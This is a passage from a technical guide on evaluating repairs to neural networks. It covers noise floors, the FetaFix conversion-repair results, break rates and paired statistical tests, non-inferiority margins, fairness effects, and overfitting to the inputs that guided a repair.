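|---|---|---|
| Restart with the same settings | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Serving software | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
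| Batch size | 8 | 15 |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

The effect of 4-bit compression is clearly larger than the noise, but the smallest 8-bit effects are hard to distinguish from it. Suppose a tool repaired the larger 4-bit model and reduced its disagreement with the original from 136 answers to 20. Restarting that model can change 22 answers by itself, so the remaining 20 would not be evidence of an unrepaired fault, and reducing the disagreement further would mean fitting the repair to noise.

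In these results, the floor differed between versions of the same model, so the evaluator should run both the reference and the repaired model more than twice. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started one compressed version three times, the three pairs of runs differed on 4, 22 and 22 answers, so two runs alone could have put the floor at 4 instead of 22. It is better to run both models under the same conditions than to subtract the floor from the measured disagreement, because the effects of changing the model and changing the conditions can partly cancel. An 8-bit version of the smaller model differed from the original on 51 answers when both used the same serving software, but on only 47 when they used different software.

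When a model samples its answers at random, two runs can disagree often even if the model hasn't changed. If it answers "hot" 70% of the time and "warm" 30% of the time, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. The evaluator should then switch off sampling or compare the probabilities the model gives each answer before and after the repair.

### How FetaFix repairs a conversion

FetaFix, the tool for repairing converted image classifiers, uses disagreement both to find faults and to accept repairs. Its test cases come from *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023), in which Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues converted three classifiers between four frameworks: PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), a version of TensorFlow for small devices. Of the 36 conversions, 11 crashed, ten produced a model that agreed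 with its source on every test image, and 15 produced a model that ran but disagreed on some images. FetaFix tries to repair those 15.

The tool checks for the six types of fault found in the survey of conversion problems. For the three that concern the input, it tries the official preprocessing settings of both frameworks, restores the source's image size, and corrects steps that rearrange the image data in the wrong order.

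The other three types concern the layers' weights and biases (constants that a layer adds to its results), their settings (such as the width of the border a layer adds around an image), and the sequence of operations. For these, FetaFix copies the source model's version into the converted model.

FetaFix decides which layers to examine first by comparing the two models' activations, the numbers that a layer produces for a given image. It takes up to 100 images on which the models agree and an equal number on which they disagree. For each activation, it calculates the difference between the models on every image, then uses the Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether the differences follow the same distribution in both groups. The images on which the models agree show how much variation is harmless. FetaFix counts the activations in each layer for which the two distributions differ at the 5% significance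 level and starts with the layer that has the most.

Ranking layers by their raw count of failures favours large layers, because about one activation in 20 fails by chance. In MobileNetV2, one of the three classifiers, the first convolutional layer has about 401,000 activations and the last has about 63,000, so chance alone would produce roughly 20,000 failures in the first and 3,000 in the last. Ranking by the share of failures would be fairer. The flaw probably had little effect on the results, because FetaFix repaired the models about as well when Louloudakis and colleagues switched off the ranking. With the ranking on, it applied up to 3.6% fewer repairs.

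FetaFix corrects input faults first, because their effects spread through every later layer. After a change it measures the disagreement rate again and keeps the change only if the rate has fallen. It stops when no disagreements remain, when it reaches its time limit, or after three unsuccessful attempts.

This acceptance rule is "greedy", meaning it depends only on the immediate effect of each step, so it can miss faults that the tool has to correct together. For example, if a model receives images of the wrong size and also arranges their data wrongly, correcting one fault may not help until the other is corrected. FetaFix handles this case by adjusting the size and the arrangement in a single repair, but it could still miss other combinations.

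### Results on the two sets of images

The guiding set was 5,500 images from a 2017 image recognition contest. Louloudakis and colleagues tested the repaired models on ImageNetV2, a separate set of 10,000 images. The table shows eight of the 15 conversions. "Differences" are places where the converted model did not match its source, and the percentages are disagreement rates before and after the repair.

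| Conversion | Differences found | Differences repaired | 5,500 guiding images | 10,000 ImageNetV2 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, TFLite to Keras | 7 | 7 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| ResNet101, PyTorch to TensorFlow | 1 | 1 | 73.90% → 0% | 56.15% → 0% |
| ResNet101, Keras to PyTorch | 75 | 1 | 36% → 0% | 89% → 0% |
| ResNet101, TensorFlow to Keras | 4 | 4 | 34.85% → 0% | 17.59% → 0% |
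| InceptionV3, TensorFlow to TFLite | 94 | 94 | 4.36% → 0% | 1.53% → 0% |
| MobileNetV2, Keras to TFLite | 97 | 97 | 49.34% → 0.33% | 31.87% → 0.28% |
| ResNet101, Keras to TFLite | 250 | 174 | 3.12% → 1.50% | 1.58% → 0.66% |
| ResNet101, TensorFlow to TFLite | 0 | 0 | 2.70% → 2.70% | 1.32% → 1.32% |

Of the 15 conversions, 12 reached zero disagreement on both sets, two still had slight disagreement, and one did not change. In the unchanged case, the source and converted models used different versions of the ONNX format. The converted model stored its weights in a different place, so FetaFix could not match the layers.

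Disagreement rates before repair varied greatly with the images used. ResNet101, converted from Keras to PyTorch, disagreed with its source model on 36% of the guiding images but on 89% of ImageNetV2. A before-and-after comparison is therefore meaningful only if both rates are measured on the same images.

The noise floor appears close to zero in this experiment. The ten conversions without known faults had no disagreements on the 10,000 ImageNetV2 images, and the repair results were the same on a server and a laptop. The remaining disagreements of 0.28% and 0.66% are therefore probably due to real faults. However, the ONNX versions of both models ran in the same software. A converted model may behave differently when it runs in its own framework on a phone, and these tests would not detect that.

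### Repaired faults and repaired behaviour

Louloudakis and colleagues report that FetaFix found 755 faults and repaired 462 of them, or 61.1%. These numbers are a poor measure of how much the models improved, because each repair counts equally regardless of how many disagreements it resolves. In the conversion of ResNet101 from PyTorch to TensorFlow, a single repair to a preprocessing setting resolved the disagreement on about 4,060 of the 5,500 guiding images. In the conversion from Keras to TFLite, 174 repairs together reduced the number of images with disagreements by about 89.

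Of the 462 repairs, 430 were replacements of weights and biases, all in four conversions. Louloudakis and colleagues trace these to the behaviour of one conversion tool, so they may have a single cause. FetaFix needed only two to seven rounds of weight repairs in each of these conversions, so it must have replaced many groups of weights in a single round. A fall in disagreement after such a round does not show which replacements were necessary.

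The 293 unrepaired "faults" are just as hard to interpret, because most were probably not faults. Of these, 285 were differences in layer settings or in the sequence of operations. When the researchers inspected such cases by hand, they found that the converter had used an equivalent calculation, for example by adding a border as a separate step instead of as a layer setting. The rate of 61.1% therefore probably understates the tool's success.

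A better summary is the share of the original disagreement that the repair removed:

relative reduction = (D_before − D_after) / D_before

On ImageNetV2, this is 100% for the 12 complete repairs, 99.1% for MobileNetV2 and 58% for ResNet101, both converted from Keras to TFLite, and 0% for the failed case.

### Zero disagreements in 10,000 images

Observing no disagreements does not prove that there are none. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

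(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 images the bound is about 0.03%, so a service that classifies a million similar images a day could still have up to about 300 disagreements daily. Some researchers use a stricter two-sided interval, which gives about 3.7/n. Blagojevich and Sunderland use this interval, so they report a bound of 0.15% for zero changes in 2,400 answers, while the formula above gives 0.125%.

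The bound of 0.03% applies to each repaired model separately. To be 95% confident about all 12 at once, an evaluator can divide the 5% risk of error among them, which raises the bound to about 0.055%. The calculation does not work for the guiding images, because FetaFix kept changing the models until their disagreements on those images disappeared. The bound also does not cover images unlike those in ImageNetV2, such as blurred or badly lit ones.

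Knowing the cause of a fault can justify more confidence than the bound alone. In the conversion of ResNet101 from PyTorch to TensorFlow, the tool found only one difference, the preprocessing. Once the preprocessing is correct, there is no known reason for the two models to disagree on any image.

### Whether the repairs lost correct predictions

Louloudakis and colleagues also checked the models after each round of repairs and found that no previously correct prediction had become wrong. This is surprising because a complete repair also copies the source model's mistakes, so any prediction that the converted model got right and its source got wrong would become wrong.

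Converting InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TFLite introduced errors of up to 0.01 in the weights, which changed some of the model's labels. In one example from the 2023 study by Louloudakis and colleagues, the source model labelled an image as a wallet and the converted model labelled it as a purse. If the image showed a purse, restoring the original weights replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

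On ImageNetV2, this conversion disagreed with its source on 153 images before the repair and on none afterwards. The claim holds only if the converted model was wrong on all 153. By the same 3/n rule, that would suggest such a model is right in at most about 2% of its disagreements with the source. The compressed language models that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested were right far more often when they disagreed with the originals. Among the larger model's 4-bit versions, the one with the smallest loss of accuracy differed from the original on 1,000 of 31,275 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another. Forcing that version to match the original would therefore lose 430 correct answers. Across all eight compressed versions, 33% to 45% of the changed answers were improvements.

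Image classifiers with 1,000 classes can be wrong in more ways, so their share of improvements may well be smaller. A share below 2% would still be surprising for a fault that alters the weights only slightly, since such changes mostly affect images on which two classes are almost tied. A share that low is more plausible for severe faults, where the converted model was rarely right.

A different meaning of "correct" could explain the result. Louloudakis and colleagues checked predictions against both the human labels and the source model. If "correct" means "the same as the source", the claim is true of the 12 complete repairs by definition, because a model that always agrees with its source cannot have lost any agreement. The claim would then provide no evidence about accuracy. To settle the question, an evaluator would need to count, for each conversion, the images on which the unrepaired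 converted model matched the human label but its source did not.

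## Measuring harm to accuracy and other behaviour

With labels, an evaluator can count the correct predictions that a repair has lost by comparing the model's answers before and after it. Suppose a classifier gets 1,400 of 10,000 test inputs wrong. A repair corrects 280 of these errors and breaks 200 answers that used to be right:

| | Wrong after | Right after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before | 1,120 | 280 (repaired) | 1,400 |
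| Right before | 200 (broken) | 8,400 | 8,600 |
| Total | 1,320 | 8,680 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises from 86.0% to 86.8%, the net result of 480 answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

### Four rates and their denominators

Four measures summarise such a table, and they divide by different totals:

- Repair rate is repaired inputs divided by inputs that were wrong before: 280/1,400 = 20%.
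- Break rate is broken inputs divided by inputs that were right before: 200/8,600 = 2.3%.
- Negative flip rate is broken inputs divided by all inputs: 200/10,000 = 2%.
- Drawdown is accuracy before the repair minus accuracy after it, on inputs unrelated to the fault.

Sohn and colleagues gave an early definition of the first two in 2019, when they introduced Arachne. The third comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), but other researchers use its name differently. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of inputs that the old model got right, so its "negative flip rate" is a break rate. The two definitions give very different results when accuracy is low. If a model answers 25% of questions correctly and an update breaks its answers to 5% of all questions, the negative flip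 rate is 5% by Yan and colleagues' definition and 20% by Sheng and Lu's.

The repair and break rates together determine the change in accuracy. Let N be the number of inputs, e the old error rate and a = 1 − e the old accuracy. A repair rate r means that r·e·N inputs become right, and a break rate b means that b·a·N become wrong. Subtracting and dividing by N gives

accuracy change = r·e − b·a

In the example, this is 0.20 × 0.14 − 0.0233 × 0.86 = 0.028 − 0.020 = 0.008. Accuracy therefore rises only if r/b is greater than a/e. For this classifier, the repair rate has to be at least 6.1 times the break rate. For a model with 99% accuracy, it has to be 99 times the break rate, so a repair that corrects 20% of the errors lowers accuracy if it breaks more than about 0.2% of the right answers.

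The identity holds only if both rates come from the same representative inputs. Sohn and colleagues measured them on the guiding sets, and counted a run as successful if it corrected at least one misclassified image there and caused no new errors. On a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled birds as deer, ordinary retraining corrected 75% of the misclassified images on average and Arachne corrected 44%. But only 20% of the retraining runs were successful, compared with 80% of Arachne's, because retraining usually caused an error on at least one of the 200 correctly classified images in the guiding set. Retraining still gave the higher overall accuracy. The better method depends on whether the user objects to every new error or only to a net loss of accuracy.

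Yan and colleagues provide a benchmark for how much breakage is normal. They compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both had an accuracy of 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one classifier with the other breaks 5.2% of all answers. To compare results between datasets, they divide the negative flip rate by (old accuracy × new error rate), the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent. The repair in the example scores 0.02/(0.86 × 0.132) = 18%. Two independently trained copies of a smaller network scored 30%. When they trained the second copy to imitate the first, with extra weight on images that the first got right, the score fell to 11% with almost the same accuracy. Careful retraining is therefore a strong alternative to any repair tool that scores above 11%.

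Drawdown is a net figure, so it can be zero even when a repair breaks many answers, if the repair corrects as many others. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoided this problem in their aircraft experiment by measuring drawdown on 5,466 inputs that the network had originally got right, where drawdown equals the break rate. Fine-tuning broke the answers on 650 of these inputs (11.9%), and provable repair broke none.

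In another experiment, they repaired an image classifier on 752 unusually difficult photographs, raising its accuracy on them from 18.6% to 100%. On about 500 ordinary photographs, where the original accuracy was 93.6%, provable repair lowered accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and fine-tuning lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4, depending on its settings. The 5.3 figure is slightly optimistic because it comes from the layer whose repair reduced accuracy least on those same photographs. The experiment did not test whether the gain carries over to new difficult photographs. Even if all of it did, such photographs would have to make up at least 6% of everyday inputs for provable repair to raise overall accuracy, and 14% to 16% for fine-tuning to do so.

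### Paired tests

A different sample of 10,000 inputs would have given slightly different counts, so the evaluator needs to know whether chance could explain a gain of 0.8 points. McNemar's test uses only the inputs that changed. If the repair had no real effect on accuracy, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a repaired one or a broken one, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

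(repaired − broken)² / (repaired + broken) = 80² / 480 = 13.3

A value this large would occur by chance about three times in 10,000, so the gain is very probably real. A 95% confidence interval shows how large it may be. With R repaired and B broken inputs,

margin of error = 1.96 × √[ ( (R + B)/N − ((R − B)/N)² ) / N ]

This comes to 0.43 percentage points, so the true gain probably lies between 0.37 and 1.23 points.

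Treating the two accuracies as results from separate samples would give a margin of error of 0.95 points, which is too wide to rule out that the repair had no effect. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, estimate that this mistake typically makes the uncertainty about 2.2 times too large for compressed language models. With the paired test, they could attribute a 0.79% drop in one model's accuracy to real damage (p ≈ 0.00002).

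The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against counting many related observations as separate evidence. For example, 10,000 frames from 50 videos may provide little more evidence than 50 independent observations. An evaluator can resample whole videos instead of frames, or use a test designed for grouped data, such as the one in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026). Testing one repaired model also does not show how much the results would vary if the tool ran again with different random numbers.

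For language models, some of the answers counted as broken changed because of noise, not the repair. *Exact on Paper* (2026) reports that sending the same requests to an unchanged model in a different order changed whether 5.9% to 6.3% of its answers to 500 mathematics problems were correct. Compressing the weights to 8 bits changed 7.1%. On a general knowledge test, reordering changed only 0.3% to 0.4% and compression changed 2.6%. Such noise should fix about as many answers as it breaks, so it has little effect on the average change in accuracy, but it inflates the break rate.

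The scoring rules have to stay the same too. In one check reported in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text raised the model's measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Showing that accuracy survived

Developers often report that a repair caused "no significant drop" in accuracy. This is weak evidence, because a small test can miss a serious drop. Suppose a repair breaks 15 of 500 test inputs and corrects 10. Accuracy falls by one point, and an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.42, which is far from significant. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.0, so a loss of almost three points has not been ruled out.

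Medical researchers handle this problem with non-inferiority tests. They set a margin in advance, the largest loss they will accept, and the new treatment passes only if the data rule out a larger loss. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above the negative margin. With a margin of one point, the repair tested on 500 inputs fails and the one tested on 10,000 passes.

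The necessary number of test inputs depends on the margin m and on p, the share of answers that change between right and wrong:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × p / m²

For a 2.5% risk of passing a repair whose loss equals the margin, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of passing a repair that leaves accuracy unchanged, z₂ is 0.84. If 4.8% of answers change, as in the example, a margin of one point requires 7.85 × 0.048/0.01² ≈ 3,770 inputs. A margin of half a point requires four times as many, about 15,100. The evaluator can estimate p on the validation set before using the test set. If the evaluator expects a small real loss, m becomes the margin minus that loss, which makes n larger.

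*Certifying Compressed Language Models* provides a table of such sample sizes for common tests. To show that accuracy has changed by less than two points in either direction, it recommends 2,164 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but only 749 from GPQA, a harder science test, because compression changes fewer answers on GPQA. These figures are too low. They give an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point loss, but only a 60% chance of ruling out both a loss and a gain of that size. For MMLU, an 80% chance of ruling out both would take about 3,000 questions. Evaluators of repairs usually need to rule out only a loss (a one-sided test), because they have no reason to reject a gain.

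The margin should reflect how much harm users can tolerate, but researchers often choose it for other reasons. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of two points because its authors thought their 2,000 test items could not reveal a smaller difference. They advise a smaller margin for users for whom a wrong action would have serious consequences. If the margin depends on the size of the test set, an evaluator with less data may, oddly, accept more harm. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) justifies its margin better, setting it below any difference that its authors thought could matter in practice.

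Even a well-chosen margin offers little protection if the test set is insensitive. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial that cannot detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are, and an insensitive test set can do the same for a model before and after repair. For example, if a repair lowers accuracy by two percentage points on 10,000 relevant images, adding 90,000 easy images that it does not affect reduces the measured loss to 0.2 points.

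Published claims rarely meet these standards. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* examines 16 claims that a compressed model is practically as good as the original. None came with a margin set in advance or with the individual answers needed for a paired test. The paper also applies a two-point margin to its collection of 1,707 published evaluations. In about 71% of them, the data could show neither that the compressed model was equivalent to the original nor that it differed.

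### Answer flips at equal accuracy

Across those 1,707 evaluations of compressed language models, a median of 12% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, more than five times the median change in accuracy.

The gains and losses cancel surprisingly well, given that a right answer to a four-option question can become wrong in three ways but a wrong answer can become right in only one. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* explains this by the model's weaker preference for its chosen answer when that answer is wrong. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the probability of the chosen option exceeded that of the next by an average of 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance could change a wrong answer more easily. One form of 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones, and somewhat more than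 a third of changed wrong answers typically become right.

Repairs seem to follow a similar pattern. In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues examined nine repairs by Arachne. The repairs tended to break answers the classifier had been unsure of, while errors it had made confidently were hard to correct. Using measures of this uncertainty, the researchers could rank a randomly chosen image whose answer broke above one whose answer didn't about 93% of the time. An evaluator with little time could therefore check uncertain inputs first. This is less reliable for language models. Sheng and Lu found that confidence best predicted broken answers on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but other signals often helped more with harder mathematics and programming.

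Researchers disagree about whether flips matter if accuracy is unchanged. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* concedes that accuracy may be enough when the test closely matches the model's real use. But it also reports that compressed models with many flips wrote worse answers in open-ended conversations, which a multiple-choice test does not measure. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur when nobody has changed the model, and that accuracy differences of up to 2%, which *Accuracy is Not All You Need* calls negligible, are often statistically significant. Both points apply to repairs, so the evaluator should report flips together with the noise floor and the paired test. Counting flips inside and outside the targeted fault separately also helps, because a repair is supposed to change the targeted answers.

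### Harm that an average hides

In the worked example, the 200 broken inputs could be spread over all classes or concentrated in one. Suppose there are ten classes of 1,000 images, each with 86% accuracy before the repair. If all the broken images are dogs and none of the repaired ones are, accuracy on dogs falls from 86% to 66% while overall accuracy rises. The evaluator should therefore compute the break rate for each class. These estimates are less precise than the overall rate because each class has only a tenth of the images, and with many classes some will seem to get worse by chance.

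Some errors also do more harm than others. With 280 answers repaired and 200 broken, the repair does net harm if a broken answer does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a repaired one prevents. In a road-sign classifier, mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign could easily do that much harm. The evaluator can weight each kind of error by its harm and compare the weighted totals before and after the repair.

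New errors may be especially harmful to people who have learned when to trust a model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who relies on a system's predictions for elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors for those patients, and the doctor does not know this.

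They tested the idea with an online game in which paid participants decided whether objects were defective. For each object, a player could accept the recommendation of an AI assistant or pay to have the right answer computed. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The assistant was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Players earned more with the updated assistant than with the old one when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but less when it did, despite the higher accuracy.

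The game exaggerates the effect in some ways. The penalty for misplaced trust was four times the reward, and the players had no knowledge of their own to help them spot errors. They also adapted to the new errors after a while. But people outside the game may be slow to notice a change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

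Bansal and colleagues propose a "compatibility score", the share of previously right answers that remain right, which is one minus the break rate. They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then again on 5,000. A model that predicted deaths in hospital improved substantially, but its compatibility score was only 40%.

### Robustness and fairness

A repair can preserve a model's ordinary accuracy but make the model easier to fool. Robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters the input slightly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends negative flips to robustness by counting the inputs on which the old model withstood an attack and the new one does not. An evaluator must attack each model separately, using the same method and the same limit on how far the input may be altered. Alterations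 designed to fool the old model may not work on the repaired one, so reusing them could make the repaired model look more robust than it is.

To measure fairness, the evaluator compares accuracy or error rates between groups of people before and after the repair. Suppose that 80% of the test cases come from group A and 20% from group B. A repair raises accuracy from 90% to 91% for A and lowers it from 86% to 84% for B. Overall accuracy rises by 0.4 points, but the gap between the groups widens from four points to seven. The evaluator should report both accuracies as well as the gap, because the gap can shrink when predictions get worse for the group with higher accuracy.

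A paired bootstrap shows how uncertain the change in the gap is. The evaluator repeatedly resamples people from the test set with replacement, keeping each person's old and new predictions together, and recalculates the change for each sample. The study of cardiovascular screening used 1,000 such samples to compare fairness gaps between models. Margins are also useful for assessing gaps between groups. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses 99% confidence intervals to test whether differences in accuracy stay within two percentage points.

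### A regression-free repair at Fujitsu

Some customers want a repair that breaks nothing. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, describe an attempt to achieve this at Fujitsu, where many customers are not computing experts and expect a repaired neural network to behave like repaired conventional software. They distinguish a weaker requirement, that overall accuracy must not fall, from a stronger one, that no right answer may become wrong within the group of images the repair targets. Even the stronger requirement allows right answers outside that group to become wrong.

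The model sorted images of cars into seven classes and was intended for security applications. Fujitsu had collected 10,186 images, which the researchers divided into training, validation, guiding and test sets. They tried to correct errors on images of partly hidden cars and on images of cars seen from the front or back. In a third experiment, they made front and back views rare during training and common afterwards, to imitate a change in conditions after a model enters use.

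Their tool, NeuRecoverLite, works much like Arachne, but it leaves alone any weights that also strongly influence right answers. Apart from terms for the loss, it scores a candidate as

score = N_patched / N_wrong + α × N_intact / N_right

N_wrong and N_right are the numbers of images in the guiding set that the model gets wrong and right before repair, and α controls how heavily the tool penalises breaking right answers. An optional rule sets a candidate's score to zero if it breaks even one right answer.

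Nakagawa and colleagues tried 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs each. For partly hidden cars, they met the weaker requirement but not the stronger one. For front and back views they met both, but accuracy improved only slightly, and even less when conditions had changed. Raising α reduced the number of both broken and repaired answers. When the researchers allowed no broken answers in either the training or the test data, the tool typically corrected at most one error and sometimes hardly changed the weights.

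Giving the tool more right images to protect unexpectedly led to more broken answers. The researchers attribute this to the score, which penalises each broken answer less when there are more right images. With α = 6 and 500 right images, each broken answer lowers the score by 6/500 = 0.012. With 1,000, the penalty is only 0.006, so each broken answer has less influence on the search. Increasing α in proportion to the number of right images would keep the penalty constant.

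The successful results are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers adjusted the settings by hand in search of a repair that broke no answers, and they highlight the cases that broke the fewest. If they used the test images to identify those cases, the images are no longer independent evidence. Even on fresh images, finding no broken answers among 300 previously right ones is compatible with a break rate of up to 1%, by the 3/n rule. Nakagawa and colleagues conclude that preventing all new errors on unknown data is inherently difficult, but that customers may still value an assurance about the images already collected.

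## Checking that a repair holds beyond the inputs that guided it

A tool can correct every input in its guiding set and leave the same fault almost unchanged on other inputs. A repair is usually overfitted in this way because the tool changed the model's behaviour only around the guiding inputs, or because someone chose it from many candidates after it happened to do well on the scoring inputs.

### Repairs that reach only the guiding inputs

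*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods on classifiers of handwritten digits. The guiding inputs were adversarial images, meaning images with slight pixel changes that make a classifier get them wrong. One method, REASSURE, corrected every guiding image in every experiment it finished, and the classifiers lost no accuracy on ordinary digits. The researchers then tried ten other altered versions of each image, with the same limit on how far a pixel could change. The repaired classifiers got between 0.3% and 51% of these right, depending on the network and the limit. Measuring only drawdown and accuracy on the guiding set would have missed this failure.

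Changing more of the model does not prevent overfitting. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired DistilBERT, a small language model used as a text classifier, on a task called RTE, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned all of its layers on 47 texts it had misclassified and 200 it had classified correctly. The repaired model classified all 47 correctly, but its accuracy on new adversarial texts fell from 37.4% to 36.3%. Hsu and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to fitting tens of millions of weights to fewer than 1,000 examples.

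### Picking the luckiest candidate

Suppose that five candidate repairs all have a true accuracy of 65%, and an evaluator scores each of them on 32 items. The standard error of one score is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 32) = 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points

If the candidates' errors are independent, the highest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value. The highest-scoring candidate will therefore score about 75%, which is 10 points too high. On 10,000 items the standard error is 0.48 points, so the excess is about half a point.

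The number of candidates matters less than the number of items. The multiplier rises from 1.16 to 1.87 with 20 candidates and to 2.51 with 100. On 10,000 items, even the best of 100 equally good candidates would score only about 1.2 points too high.

Candidates usually start from the same model and share many errors, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), because luck shared by all the candidates doesn't affect which one wins. With ρ = 0.75, the excess on 32 items falls from 10 points to 5. The excess is also smaller when one candidate really is much better than the others, since it would probably have won anyway.

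Evaluators may choose among candidate repairs without noticing, because each random seed, learning rate or choice of layer produces another one. For example, Sotoudeh and Thakur reported a drawdown of 5.3 points for their repair on 752 difficult photographs, which was the lowest among seven repaired layers. If the seven repairs had been equally good and their errors independent, choosing the lowest would have made the drawdown look about two points too small. The real bias is probably smaller, because repairs to later layers did consistently less harm than repairs to earlier ones.

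Such a choice can also favour a tool's competitors. Chi and colleagues tried every eligible layer for two rival tools and reported each tool's best result. Any resulting bias makes their own tool's lead look smaller, so it can't explain that lead.

### Using a validation set many times

Choosing a repair on a validation set and scoring it on a test set removes the selection bias from the final score. But the validation set becomes less useful each time its scores influence the next candidate repair.

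Suppose a tool makes five variants of a model in every round. Each variant changes the answers on 50 of 1,000 validation images between right and wrong, and gains and losses are equally likely, so none of the variants is truly better. The net change for one variant has a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7 answers, and the best of five gains about eight. The tool keeps that variant and starts the next round from it. If each round affects different images, validation accuracy rises by about eight points after ten rounds, while true accuracy does not change. Choosing once from 50 variants of the original model would have inflated the score by only 1.6 points. Most of the inflation therefore comes from starting each round with the variant that scored best in the previous one.

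In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout as a remedy. A program keeps the validation set hidden and compares each candidate's score on it with the candidate's score on the data used to produce it. If the two scores are close, the program returns only the score on the known data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the validation score with some random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold to hide the exact point at which its response changes. The person or tool choosing a candidate therefore learns very little about individual validation items and has little to overfit to. The program can return only a fixed number of validation scores, after which the evaluator needs new data.

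The method suits model repair less well than ordinary training. Repair tools often raise the score on the guiding inputs to 100%, so that score usually differs from the validation score, and almost every question uses up some of the allowance. The noise must also be small compared with the differences of interest, which is impossible with a few dozen items. For most repairs, it is simpler to consult the validation set only a few times.

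### Passing the tests and being correct

Program-repair researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the available tests and "correct" if the program then does what it should. Generating more patches per bug can widen the gap between the share of bugs that get a plausible patch and the share that get a correct one. Suppose each patch has a 20% chance of being correct and a further 10% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. With one attempt per bug, 30% of bugs get a plausible patch and 20% get a correct one. If the tool makes ten independent attempts and keeps the first patch that passes, 97% of bugs get a plausible patch but only 65% get a correct one.

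*A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025, later extended to April 2026) examines 66 systems that use language models to repair programs. It reports that published scores on the same benchmark often aren't comparable, because papers may allow different numbers of attempts, use different versions of the benchmark, or judge patches by stricter or weaker tests. Some systems are also given the bug's location in advance. The survey lists weak test suites as a recurring risk, so a higher score may reflect easier tests instead of better patches.

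A model that is correct on all the inputs that guided its repair is like a program with a plausible patch, which passes its tests but may still be wrong. The evaluator can then test the model on inputs that differ from the guiding inputs in progressively more ways.

### The order of the checks

The evaluator should first test the repair on unseen inputs that trigger the same fault. To get them, the evaluator collects inputs that trigger the fault before the repair starts and sets some aside. Near-duplicates, such as frames from one video or altered copies of one photograph, must stay on the same side of the split. Some of the set-aside errors would disappear after almost any change to the model, because a wrong answer often scores only slightly higher than the right one. A random weight change of the same size as the repair is therefore a useful baseline.

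It also helps to vary the size of the guiding set. When Hsu and colleagues repaired DistilBERT's errors in judging whether a review is positive or negative, accuracy on new adversarial texts was 33.2% with 10 guiding texts, 51.0% with 25, 60.5% with 50, and 69.0% with all 108. Accuracy was still rising at 108, so more guiding texts would probably have raised it further. But accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 97.9% with 10 guiding texts to 91.4% with 108.

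The next test uses inputs with the same fault from an independently collected source, such as different cameras, writers or hospitals. Inputs from the same collection can share accidental features. If one program added fog to all the images, for example, a repair might work on that program's fog and fail on real fog. Louloudakis and colleagues similarly checked FetaFix's repairs on ImageNetV2. Hsu and colleagues took their guiding and test texts from separate parts of the same adversarial benchmark, and the same six attack methods produced both. Their results therefore show that the repair works on new texts, but not that it would work against a new kind of attack.

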